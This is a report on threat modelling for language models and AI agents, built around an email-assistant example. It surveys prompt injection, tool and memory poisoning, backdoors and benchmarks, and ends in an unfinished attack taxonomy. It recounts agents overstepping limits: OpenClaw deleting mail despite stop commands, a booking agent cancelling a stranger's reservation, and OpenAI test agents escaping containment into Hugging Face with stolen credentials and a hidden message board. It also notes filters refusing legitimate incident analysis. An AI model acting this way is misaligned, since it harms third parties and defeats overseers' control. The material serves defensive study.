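# Threat Modelling for Language Models, AI Agents and AI-Assisted Malware, and the Limits of Laboratory Tests

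## Language models, agents and malware: the background

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, before anything has gone wrong, who might attack a computer system and how. A threat model specifies what a defender wants to protect and from whom, what access and goal the attacker has, and what would count as a successful attack. Engineers have long written threat models for ordinary software. Language models complicate this work because people both attack them and use them to attack others, and the models sometimes cause damage that no attacker planned. Much of the evidence about these threats comes from controlled tests, and how well those tests predict events in systems that people actually use is a separate question.

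### One stream of text

A language model is a program that takes text and computes what is likely to come next. It processes text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 entries (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through many layers of computation, which adjust each token's numbers to reflect the tokens around it. It then computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a three-paragraph answer takes several hundred rounds. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text, mostly from the web, and then train it further to follow instructions.

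Everything the model works from in an exchange has to fit into its context, a stretch of text of limited length. A company that builds a product on a model usually puts its own instructions first, then the user's question, then any documents the question concerns. The model receives all three as a single sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part begins and ends, and training can teach the model to give the company's instructions more weight, but the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence.

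In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases to explain why this troubles security engineers. Attackers used to type database commands into the boxes on web pages, and badly written sites would run them. Programmers fixed this by sending visitors' input through a separate channel, which the database never reads as a command. A language model has no such channel, since "there is only ever 'next token'", so it can treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. David C doubts that anyone will be able to fix this as completely as programmers fixed the database problem.

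Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) give a mathematical version of the argument in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They imagine an observer who looks at one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best guesser is wrong one time in twenty. For raw embeddings some overlap is certain, because the word "the" gets the same numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Deeper in the network, where context has changed those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it, so the result is weaker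 than the paper's claims of impossibility. It also does not apply where a separate program outside the model decides which actions to allow. The result supports the claim that nobody can guarantee that a model of the usual design will keep instructions and data apart every time, but it does not establish how often a well-trained model will fail.

### From model to agent

On its own, a language model produces only text. In Barolo's example, if someone asks for today's weather in Vienna, the model can output either a statement that it has no access to the information or an invented answer. Developers get around this by training the model to write a tool call, a short structured request that names a function and its inputs, when a task requires something from outside the model. The software around the model, not the model itself, then runs the function and adds the result to the context, and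 the model continues from there.

That surrounding software is the scaffold, which gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results, with the scaffold repeating the cycle until the task is finished. Six cyber security agencies from five countries describe agents in much the same way in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They add that, unlike earlier language-model systems, agents make long-term plans and work towards objectives that the user has only partly specified. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of the task.

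*Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) points out that ChatGPT is a software system built around a language model, rather than a language model itself. An attack may exploit the model or the ordinary code around it, and a defence that protects one may give the other no protection.

For example, an assistant can read its owner's email and send replies, and the owner asks it to answer whatever needs an answer today. One pass through the loop goes roughly as follows.

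1. **Reading.** The scaffold assembles the context: the developer's instructions, descriptions of the two tools (one fetches messages, the other sends them), any notes from earlier sessions, and the owner's request. The model writes a call to the fetching tool. The scaffold runs it, and the text of three unread messages joins the context.
2. **Deciding.** The model continues from this longer text. It may first write out some intermediate reasoning: two of the messages are newsletters, while the third comes from a supplier who wants to confirm a delivery on Thursday.
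3. **Acting.** The model writes a call to the sending tool, with a recipient and the text of a reply. Depending on how the developer built the scaffold, it sends the reply at once or shows it to the owner first. A confirmation comes back into the context as more text, and the next pass begins.

After the first step, the supplier's words are in the same stream as the owner's request. The owner never gave the supplier the right to direct the assistant, but nothing in the stream prevents the supplier's words from doing so. If the assistant could only write summaries, a hostile message could at worst produce a bad summary. With the sending tool, it could do more harm. David C advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the system can call.

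A language model retains nothing from one session to the next. Its apparent memory is text that the scaffold saves and later puts back into the context. When the history of a long task outgrows the available space, many scaffolds replace it with a shorter summary. This step, known as compaction, can lose information. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw connected to her inbox. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of messages and continued despite her commands to stop, until she physically intervened. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them. It also gives Yue's explanation that her instruction to ask for approval was lost during compaction.

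### Safeguards

Companies that offer models to the public add safeguards against misuse. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that inspect the model's inputs and outputs. In account checks, the company reviews who is using the service and for what. OpenAI, for example, banned several organised hacking groups that, according to Schröer and colleagues, had used its models to research targets, prepare malicious code and continue their work after a break-in.

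Safeguards are part of a particular deployment, so the same model can run elsewhere without some of them. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) recounts that OpenAI left out the filters used in its public products when it measured the limits of its models' hacking ability. Safeguards can also block legitimate work. In July 2026, commercial models refused to help staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, analyse attackers' commands after a break-in, because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder.

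For the email assistant, a safeguard might stop the owner from using it to write fraudulent messages. A rule that the owner must approve every outgoing message instead limits what the agent can do, whatever text the model produces. How well this rule works depends on how carefully the owner checks each message.

### Malware and the stages of an intrusion

Malware is software written to act against the interests of the people whose computers it runs on. It may steal passwords, lock files until the owner pays, or let an outsider control the machine. It is usually one tool in a longer operation called an intrusion. Security specialists divide intrusions into stages and call the sequence a kill chain. Schröer and colleagues use a version with seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's goal, but three broader stages are enough for most purposes.

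In the first stage, the attacker gains access, for example by getting an employee to open a malicious attachment, logging in with a stolen password, or exploiting a flaw in a server that faces the internet. The attacker then moves from the first machine to others (lateral movement) and acquires accounts with wider rights (privilege escalation), while keeping a line of communication open to the outside. In the last stage, the attacker pursues the objective, which might be to copy a customer database or shut down a factory. The first machine is often of little value. A defender who notices the spread in time can still prevent most of the damage, so an attacker's stealth matters as well as their skill.

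Attackers can carry out some stages of an intrusion without specially written malware. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which attackers had AI agents carry out intrusions with standard tools. AI can also help write malware or form part of it, and its share of the work varies widely.

### Three meanings of "adversarial AI"

The term "adversarial AI" has no settled meaning. Schröer and colleagues use it only for AI that is the target of an attack, use "offensive AI" for AI that is used to carry one out, and complain that researchers and journalists confuse the two. Their definition of offensive AI requires intent and explicitly excludes harm from negligence or misconfiguration. People also call an AI system "adversarial" when it does something harmful that nobody asked for, which neither definition covers. Each of these three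 cases needs a different threat model.

**Attacks on an AI system.** *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and internal data. An outsider sends an employee one email. When Copilot processes it in normal use, it can retrieve internal data and leak them to the outsider, even if the employee clicks on nothing. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, describes a similar flaw found a few months later in another email assistant, where a single untrusted message caused the assistant to pass on the contents of dozens of others. The assistant's maker has since fixed the flaw. In the threat model for such a case, the defender protects whatever the assistant can read, and the attacker is anyone who can send an email. The attacker needs no account or malware, and succeeds when data leave the company.

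**Attacks carried out with AI.** Otto reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) that in November 2026 Google's threat analysts attributed an attack of this kind to a group with its own AI system. The AI in these attacks does what its operator wants, so nobody is tricking it and protecting it would not help. Defenders need to protect the victim's network, which may contain no AI. The threat model has to cover how much faster or cheaper the attacker has become and what signs the attack leaves behind. The Google analysts found that these tools trade stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces.

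An AI agent can cause harm that nobody asked for. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a press report about a man who had an AI assistant book his gym classes. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), it discovered that any user could cancel another's reservation and removed a stranger from the list, which it could not undo. The man had not asked it to remove anyone. A threat model that begins by listing attackers would have missed this case, which had no attacker. It would have to begin with what the agent can do, including to people who don't know about it.

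The break-in at Hugging Face belongs under both the second and the third heading. The intruders were OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had set them hacking tasks to measure their ability, and in pursuing the test's objective they got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. Siddik treats the details as preliminary because they come from the organisations involved, but the outline is clear enough. The agents used stolen credentials and lateral movement, so Hugging Face's defenders needed the threat model for attacks carried out with AI. They needed the same alarms whether or not OpenAI intended any of it, although intent affects how one assigns blame. OpenAI needed the threat model for agents that take harmful actions no one requested, as its agents had done. They had also set up a message board to exchange techniques, and Axios reports that OpenAI's researchers at first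 did not know it existed.

Researchers test attacks in the laboratory because they can repeat them many times, change one condition at a time, and let them succeed without a real victim. Incidents in the field come one by one, often with incomplete records, and only after people have begun to rely on the system.

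## What a threat model states and how one is built

Every laboratory test of an attack assumes a particular attacker, and the result means little without a description of that attacker. Suppose two teams test the email assistant. One team tries only what a stranger could do by writing to the owner, while the other uses a copy of the model and makes as many attempts as it likes. They will probably report different results, though neither has made a mistake. A threat model records these choices about the attacker before testing starts.

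### The parts

A threat model has seven parts: assets, adversary, access, goal, trust boundaries, success criterion and assumptions. Assets are the things to protect. For the email assistant, they include the contents of the mailbox and the owner's reputation, since the assistant writes in the owner's name. Access covers what the adversary knows and what they can interact with. A trust boundary is a point where content or authority passes between parties that the defender trusts to different degrees, such as the point where a stranger's message enters the model's context. The success criterion must name an observable event. Assumptions are what the defender takes for granted and does not try to defend.

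The success criterion is easy to leave vague. An attack on the assistant could count as successful when the model writes a call to the sending tool, when a message leaves the mailbox, or when the attacker reads it. If the owner has to approve every outgoing message, the model may often write the call while messages rarely leave the mailbox. Two testers using different criteria could then run the same attacks on the same system and report very different success rates.

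The US standards agency NIST's attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attackers' goals into four groups. An attacker may want to stop a system working for other people (availability), make it act against its purpose (integrity), get at restricted information (privacy), or get round the limits its owner has placed on its use (misuse). In misuse, the attacker is usually a user of the system, and the people who need protecting may have no connection with it.

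### What the attacker knows and controls

Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and design. Few real attackers know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers assume it in order to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and uses the same interface as everyone else. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For instance, the attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameters, the numbers set during training.

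An attacker's access depends on what they can control as well as what they know. For systems that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues list four kinds of control. An attacker may be able to insert material into the training data, send queries to the model, alter documents or web pages that the model later reads, or modify the model itself. Anyone can modify a model once its developer has published its parameters.

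The stranger who writes to the owner of the email assistant has less access than the attacker in most black-box tests, who can send inputs and study the outputs. The stranger controls a document the model will read, but cannot query the model and sees its output only if a reply arrives. If the assistant is a commercial product, however, the stranger can buy it, fill a mailbox with invented messages and practise the attack there. Attackers have long done something similar with image classifiers, preparing an attack on a model they know fully and then using it on one they don't. For a widely sold assistant, it is safer to assume that the attacker has practised.

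### Threat models and the documents around them

A list of vulnerabilities records known or suspected flaws. It can be written without an attacker in mind, and a flaw on it may not matter for a given system. For example, a flaw in how agents run code is no threat to the email assistant if the assistant never runs code. A threat model can also describe an attack that needs no flaw in the ordinary sense. The assistant's permissions to read and send mail are enough for a leak.

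A threat model identifies the attacks that a risk assessment has to weigh, and the assessment adds how likely each attack is and how bad the outcome would be. Vassilev and colleagues define risk in roughly those terms but decline to recommend how much an organisation should accept, since that depends on the use case. Estimating the likelihoods requires evidence from outside the threat model.

In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and try to break the system. The threat model defines what access they may use and what counts as success. If they fail, they have learned only about the attacker it describes. A team that may only send emails could find no weakness even if the assistant is vulnerable to someone who supplies one of its tools.

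### Drawing the system and asking what can go wrong

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, reduced the procedure to four questions. What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job? Following them puts the work in a sensible order and includes a final check. The questions don't include a way to find the answers, so most teams combine them with a more specific method.

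A diagram answers the first question. For the email assistant, it shows the owner, the scaffold, the model, the mail server, the stored notes from earlier sessions, and the outsiders who write to the owner or receive replies. Arrows show what passes between them. The model probably runs on another company's computers, so it has a separate box outside the owner's.

The designer next marks the arrows that cross a trust boundary. One carries incoming mail, which puts text from any sender into the same context as the owner's request. Another carries the model's output to the sending tool, which turns text into an action taken with the owner's authority. A third carries the owner's mail to the company that runs the model.

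Many software teams use STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999, to find what can go wrong at each crossing. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. At the incoming-mail boundary, examples of the first five are a forged sender address, a message altered in transit, a dispute over whether the owner or the assistant wrote a reply, a leak of other people's mail, and a flood of messages that uses up the owner's budget for model calls.

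Prompt injection belongs under elevation of privilege, since it gives a stranger's text the owner's authority, but the fit is poor. In ordinary software, elevation means that somebody got past a permission check. In prompt injection every check passes, because the assistant has permission to send mail. STRIDE helps the designer identify the right consequence but not how it comes about. It also has no category for an assistant that sends the wrong thing by mistake.

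### Choosing responses and checking them

A designer can remove a threat by dropping a feature, reduce it with a control, pass it to someone else by contract or insurance, or accept it. The obvious control for the leak is to let the assistant send mail only to people already in the conversation. This stops it from forwarding the mailbox to an unknown address, but the attacker, the supplier who asks about Thursday's delivery, is already in the conversation. The assistant's reply to the supplier can include text from the owner's other messages.

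The control therefore has to limit what is in the model's context while it writes. The scaffold currently puts all three unread messages into one context. It could instead open a fresh context for each conversation and block the model from fetching anything outside that conversation. An instruction injected through the supplier's message could then expose only the supplier's own correspondence. Vassilev and colleagues mention similar designs, such as several models with different permissions, for systems whose builders assume that injection will sometimes work. The drawback is that the assistant can no longer look up what a colleague wrote about Thursday to answer the supplier, and has to ask the owner instead.

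The last step is checking. The designer can fill a test mailbox with invented mail, put a distinctive phrase in each conversation, and see whether a phrase from one ever appears in a reply to another. The designer should also review the drawing of the system, because the responses to the threats have changed it, and repeat the whole exercise whenever the model, the tools or the scaffold change.

### What the catalogues add and leave out

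Designers who rely on imagination alone will miss things, so several organisations publish catalogues to help. NIST's is strongest on vocabulary. It sorts attacks by type of system, stage of development, goal, capability and knowledge, which helps a designer state the access and goal parts of a threat model precisely. Its examples include two close to the email assistant, a message that makes the model forward mail to the attacker and one that makes it send copies of the message to everyone in the address book. But the March 2025 edition has only about half a page on agents, where Vassilev and colleagues call security research on them early-stage. It also leaves out failures that don't involve an attacker.

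MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, describes attacks on AI systems from the attacker's point of view in its knowledge base *ATLAS* (2026). ATLAS sorts techniques under 16 tactics, which are the aims an intruder pursues during an attack, such as stealing credentials or gathering data. Fourteen of them correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary intrusions. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI. According to the entry on lateral movement, agents make good targets because they commonly have wider permissions than ordinary user accounts.

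ATLAS also grades the evidence behind each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The grade reflects only recorded evidence, so it can be lower than common sense would suggest. For example, reading a target's published research papers is graded only "feasible", although attackers can clearly do it. A "realized" grade also doesn't show how often attackers have used the technique.

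The ATLAS catalogue changes fast. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of work, much of it on agents, and a move to monthly releases. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, the agent that Summer Yue had connected to her inbox, and looked for techniques that attackers depend on, where one control might block many attacks. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) values ATLAS mainly as a shared vocabulary, because it has seen teams without one overlook risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

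ATLAS's entries on agents include poisoning an agent's memory, a threat that the first drawing of the email assistant missed. The drawing treated the stored notes as part of the scaffold, and so as trusted, although the assistant may have written them after reading a stranger's message. Text from that message could take effect months later, so the drawing needs a fourth trust boundary for the notes.

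OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of security flaws in web applications, published a ranked list of risks for language-model applications in August 2026. The risks are, in order: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. "Excessive agency" means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. OWASP (2026) advises builders to assume that the AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls on what it can reach.

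According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the ranking gives three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to incident records. The records come from public vulnerability databases, which yielded 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried or if victims hadn't noticed. Voters put misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top on incidents. Security practitioners are used to looking for attackers, and misinformation often involves none.

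A risk's rank doesn't show how much it matters for a particular system. Unbounded consumption ranks sixth, but it could be the main worry for a free public chatbot, while a company whose only users are its staff might put it last. OWASP (2025) released a separate list in December 2025 for models that act, as opposed to those that serve as a component in an application. The email assistant falls under both lists. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* names some of the second list's entries, including hijacked goals, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, and exploitation of the trust people place in an agent. The list comes with a principle called least agency, which Aikido summarises as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks.

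Ken Huang's MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, is a threat-modelling method for multi-agent systems. It divides a system into seven layers: the underlying models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the ecosystem in which agents interact with users and each other. The designer looks for threats within each layer, then across layers. This reveals targets that a data-flow diagram can miss, such as the logs a company uses to monitor its agents. MAESTRO does not provide a success criterion, and several of its layers are nearly empty for a single assistant with two tools.

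Research papers are a poor substitute for any of these. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt mainly with an agent's inputs, mostly prompt injection and jailbreaks, while four papers (4.7%) dealt mainly with what an agent does through its tools. They say this balance does not match real-world risk. However, they coded each paper by its primary vulnerability, so a study of an injection that leads to tool misuse may be counted only under input. Even so, a designer who took threats from this literature would spend most of the time on inputs.

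### The finished threat model

The table below puts the pieces together. Letters link each response to its trust boundary.

| Part | Email assistant |
|---|---|
| System | A language model with one tool that fetches mail and one that sends it, a store of notes, and the owner's mailbox. The model runs on a provider's computers. |
| Assets | The contents of the mailbox; the owner's authority to write to other people; the owner's budget. |
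| Adversary | Anyone who can email the owner, including a regular correspondent or someone who has taken over a correspondent's account. |
| Access | Controls the text of their own messages. Has no account on the system and sees only the replies they receive. Knows the product and has rehearsed on another copy. |
| Goals | Obtain other people's messages; have the assistant write to others in the owner's name; run up costs. |
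| Harm with no adversary | The assistant sends a wrong or unwanted message. |
| Trust boundaries | (A) Incoming mail enters the context. (B) Saved notes re-enter the context. (C) The model's output reaches the sending tool. (D) Mail goes to the model provider. |
| Success criterion | Text from one conversation reaches anyone outside it without the owner having asked for that; or any message leaves without approval; or the day's spending passes its limit. |
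| Responses | (A) A fresh context for each conversation, with no fetching from outside it, and a daily cap on model calls. (B) Only the owner's own typed words go into notes. (C) The scaffold holds each message until the owner approves its text and recipient. (D) A contract on how the provider stores mail; the owner accepts the remaining risk. |
| Assumptions | The owner's devices and account are secure. The scaffold's code works. The provider supplies the model it advertises. The owner reads messages before approving them. |
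| Check | Invented mail with a distinctive phrase in each conversation; repeat after any change to the model, tools or scaffold. |

The last assumption is the weakest. An owner who gets forty drafts a day will start approving them by reflex, and then the response at C gives very little protection. The success criterion accounts for this by counting a leak as a failure even if the owner approved the message. If it required only that no message leave without approval, a leak that a hurried owner approved would count as a success for the defence.

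Boundary A is the better protection because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But if the supplier's own conversation with the owner includes a confidential note from a colleague who was copied in earlier, the assistant can still leak that note to the supplier. The designer might hide such messages from the model, or accept the risk and record it.

### Threat snapshots

A tester needs a runnable version of the threats that a table like this describes in words. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) proposes the threat snapshot, which captures an agent's state at a single call to its model. The snapshot records what the agent is for, what it is doing at that moment, and the full context the model would receive. It also specifies how the attack enters that context, what the attacker is after, and a rule that scores the output from 0 to 1.

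At step t, the agent has a context C. An insertion function puts an attack a into it to make a poisoned context C(a), the model m produces the output m(C(a)), and the scoring rule measures how close that output is to what the attacker wanted. Analysing one call is enough because the model keeps nothing between calls. The scoring rule is needed to judge whether an attack succeeded, because software that picks tokens at random can give two different answers to the same harmless question. Bazinska and colleagues say that an attacker exploits a vulnerability when the poisoned output differs from the normal one, which is too broad if taken literally.

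For the email assistant, one snapshot would hold the context just after the fetching tool returns the three messages. The attack goes into the body of the supplier's message. The attacker wants the assistant to call the sending tool with text from another message, and the score is the share of that text that appears in the call.

The study built ten snapshots around invented applications, including a travel planner that reads web pages, a coding assistant, and a legal assistant that searches documents. Each snapshot had three versions. The first gave the model minimal security instructions. The second gave it fuller instructions and, where relevant, more harmless material in the context. The third added a defence to the first, in which the same model judged the exchange. The researchers then ran the snapshots as a game. The 947 players, each facing one of seven models at random, submitted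 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) scored above 75 out of 100.

The team ran the successful attacks again on all seven models and kept the seven best for each of the 30 snapshot versions, 210 in total. The finished benchmark runs all 21 attacks for an application against each version of it five times, which gives 3,150 scored outputs per model (30 × 21 × 5). A model's vulnerability score is the average of those scores. The selected attacks averaged 0.56 across models, while the weaker set that the team released to the public averaged 0.18. Testing the same systems with the public set would therefore have produced a vulnerability score about a third as high.

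Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models. Most were more secure when they reasoned before answering, but the very smallest were not. Size on its own made no clear difference. More capable models were generally more secure, though the two most capable ranked only eighth and fourteenth for security. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

The comparison had limits even when it was made. The players had attacked seven models, so most of the 34 were tested with attacks that nobody had adapted to them, which may have made the newer ones look better than they were. The confidence intervals come from resampling the repeated answers to fixed attacks, so they reflect how much a model's answers vary but not how much the choice of attacks matters. The team examined that choice separately and found that the ranking was fairly stable and that attack quality made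 the largest difference.

The game also had its own threat model. Players received a description of the application and a numerical score after each attempt. This matches an attacker who has bought the product and is practising on it, but it is far more information than a stranger would have after sending one email and getting no reply.

A snapshot covers a single model call, so it leaves out whatever happens before and after it. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure what a poisoned document does to the model but not how likely the agent is to retrieve it. They also don't measure how an attack spreads through the rest of the system. For the email assistant, the snapshot ends when the model writes the call to the sending tool, so the owner's approval, which comes later, doesn't affect the score. The snapshot does capture the effect of fresh contexts, because they change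 what the model sees.

Bazinska and colleagues propose chaining snapshots to represent longer attacks. In one example, a research agent reads the web and writes reports, and a trading agent buys shares based on them. One snapshot tests whether a web page can plant text in the report, and another tests whether text in the report can trigger a purchase. They suggest taking the lowest score in the chain as a lower bound on the risk of the whole attack. But if the scores are treated as probabilities, the lowest score is an upper bound for any single chain, because every step has to succeed. If the first step works half the time and the second works in 40% of the cases where the first has worked, the lowest score is 0.4, but the probability that both succeed is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. They call the lowest score a lower bound because an attacker may have other routes, which is true, but those routes won't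 necessarily make up the difference.

### When the agent is the possible adversary

The discussion so far assumes that the agent works for the defender until an outsider turns it against them. OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face without an outsider's influence, so they are a hard case for the definition. We can imagine writing, before that test, the threat model OpenAI would have needed.

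The concept of a trust boundary still applies well to language models and agents. Trust boundaries run around the test environment and through every tool, and they matter mainly where the model's output crosses them and becomes action. Assets are also clear enough, although many belong to third parties who have no say in the threat model.

The concept of access fits less well when the attacker is an AI agent. A defender has to estimate what access a human attacker has. An agent starts with the access its developer gave it, so its access is partly a design decision, and the defender has to estimate what more it could acquire, such as stolen credentials. The labels "white-box" and "black-box" no longer apply, because they grade what an attacker knows about a model, and here the model is the attacker. What matters instead is how much the agent knows about its scaffold and about the people and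 programs watching it. It reads its own instructions and tool descriptions, so it starts out knowing more than most outsiders.

The adversary and the goal are the hardest parts of a threat model to apply here, because both assume someone who wants to do harm. OpenAI's agents and the gym-booking assistant had no such aim. Their goals grew out of their tasks, and a designer cannot list such goals in advance. One remedy is to drop the goal and list outcomes that must never happen, such as an agent reaching a computer outside the test network. This gives a clear success criterion but leaves a red team with no adversary to imitate. The other is to assume that the agent wants each of those outcomes and will use all its skill to bring it about. This tests the barriers hard but may also justify controls so tight that the agent is useless. The first remedy seems better for deciding what counts as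 failure, and the second for testing containment.

The assumptions also need review. Threat models normally treat the attacker and defender as separate parties, but when a company has one copy of a model check another copy's work, the same model is both the possible attacker and the defender. A new version of the model can also suddenly change the adversary's skill while the rest of the threat model stays the same.

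The catalogues vary in how useful they are for failures that arise without an attacker. NIST's taxonomy excludes them, but OWASP's list for agents includes "rogue agents", as NeuralTrust notes. ATLAS defines its tactics in terms of an adversary, but its vocabulary still fits because credential theft and lateral movement look much the same whoever carries them out.

The email assistant's table has only one row for this case, harm with no adversary. The response in that row is to require the owner's approval at boundary C, which works only if the scaffold's code enforces it. Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was text in the agent's context, and no code enforced it.

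## Attack classes against language models and agents

The email assistant's designer overlooked the stored notes until consulting a catalogue. A list of attack classes guards against such gaps more systematically. An attack class is a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism, so a designer who has considered every class should seldom be surprised by a new variant of an old attack. The list's usefulness depends on the rule its makers used to decide whether two attacks belong in the same class.

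### When two attacks are the same

A red team can report thousands of successful attacks that are the same attack in different words, so more examples don't necessarily mean more kinds of attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit rule so far for deciding whether two attacks are different. They screened 186 papers, security advisories and incident reports available by July 2026 and kept 98. Two coders read these independently, and a resolver settled their disagreements by going back to the sources. The study counted "atomic attacks". Two descriptions count as different attacks if the causal mechanism or the attack surface differs materially, or if the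 attacker's access, the delivery, or the points of insertion and activation differ enough to make it another process. A change of wording, victim model, goal or resulting harm is not enough.

If attacks are classified by the weakness they exploit, an instruction hidden in a web page and one hidden in an email usually belong to the same class, because both exploit the model's failure to separate instructions from data. Two attacks in one file can belong to different classes if one relies on the model obeying a sentence and the other on the computer running code.

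Each of the 284 attacks counted belongs to exactly one of eight classes, chosen by its decisive mechanism. Separate fields record the delivery channel, the target and the impact. If one message makes the email assistant leak mail and another uses the same mechanism to run up the owner's bill, the two attacks have the same class but different impacts. The class helps the designer choose a defence, and the other fields help in judging how much that defence matters.

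### The eight classes

| Class | Attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 38 |
| Tool and action-layer attacks | 70 | 21 |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | 21 |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | 12 |
| Backdoors and trigger-conditioned compromise | 19 | 14 |
| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | 24 | 10 |
| Skills and supply-chain attacks | 51 | 17 |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | 11 | 4 |
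| Total | 284 | 98 (some appear under several classes) |

Of the 57 **prompt injection** attacks, 52 take effect as soon as the model processes the untrusted text. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types to the agent, from indirect injection, where the attacker supplies something the agent reads. It also describes unintentional injection, where a badly worded request overrides the developer's instructions. *Agents of Chaos* leaves out unintentional injection because it covers only malicious attacks.

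**Tool attacks** exploit the way agents choose and use tools. An agent reads each tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs, often supplied through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. Anyone who controls this text can steer which tool the agent picks or what data it sends to the tool, without running any code. A tool can also be harmless when someone reviews it and become malicious later.

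In **memory and retrieval poisoning**, the attacker plants content in the agent's saved notes or in documents it searches. Thirty-one of the 34 attacks take effect when the agent later retrieves or recalls that content.

**Multi-agent attacks** depend on one agent trusting another. The next agent treats a compromised agent's output as an instruction or as evidence, and messages that look harmless individually can be harmful in combination.

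A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that stays off until a particular trigger appears. Attackers usually train it into a model's parameters, but can also put it into a workflow or a template. All 19 attacks in this class activate on a trigger because the class is defined that way. Truong-Le and colleagues make the same point about the 18 multi-agent attacks, all of which spread between agents.

**Computer-use and coding-agent attacks** target agents that operate a browser or a command line, where the model's output becomes a command. The damage depends mostly on what the agent's account is allowed to do. An agent with access to a company's live database can do far more harm than one confined to a test folder.

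**Supply-chain attacks** reach an agent through components that somebody else wrote, such as skills. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with code, that equips an agent for a task. A digital signature proves who published a skill but not that it is safe, and a scanner can miss harmful content in an auxiliary file or on a remote server.

In **goal, task and planning manipulation**, the attacker alters the agent's plan by leading it through steps that each look legitimate but together produce a bad result, so checking the steps individually finds nothing. Only four sources cover this class.

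Tool attacks are the largest class by number of attacks, but prompt injection has the most sources. Sources on tool attacks yielded an average of 3.3 attacks each, compared with 1.5 for prompt injection. This could mean that tools give attackers more ways in, or only that papers about tools divide their subject more finely.

### From insertion to recovery

*Agents of Chaos* describes an attack's course in six stages. For the email assistant they might go as follows.

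1. **Insertion.** A stranger puts malicious text into a message.
2. **Exposure and selection.** The assistant fetches the message along with others.
3. **Interpretation and planning.** The model takes a sentence in the message for a rule that the owner wants followed.
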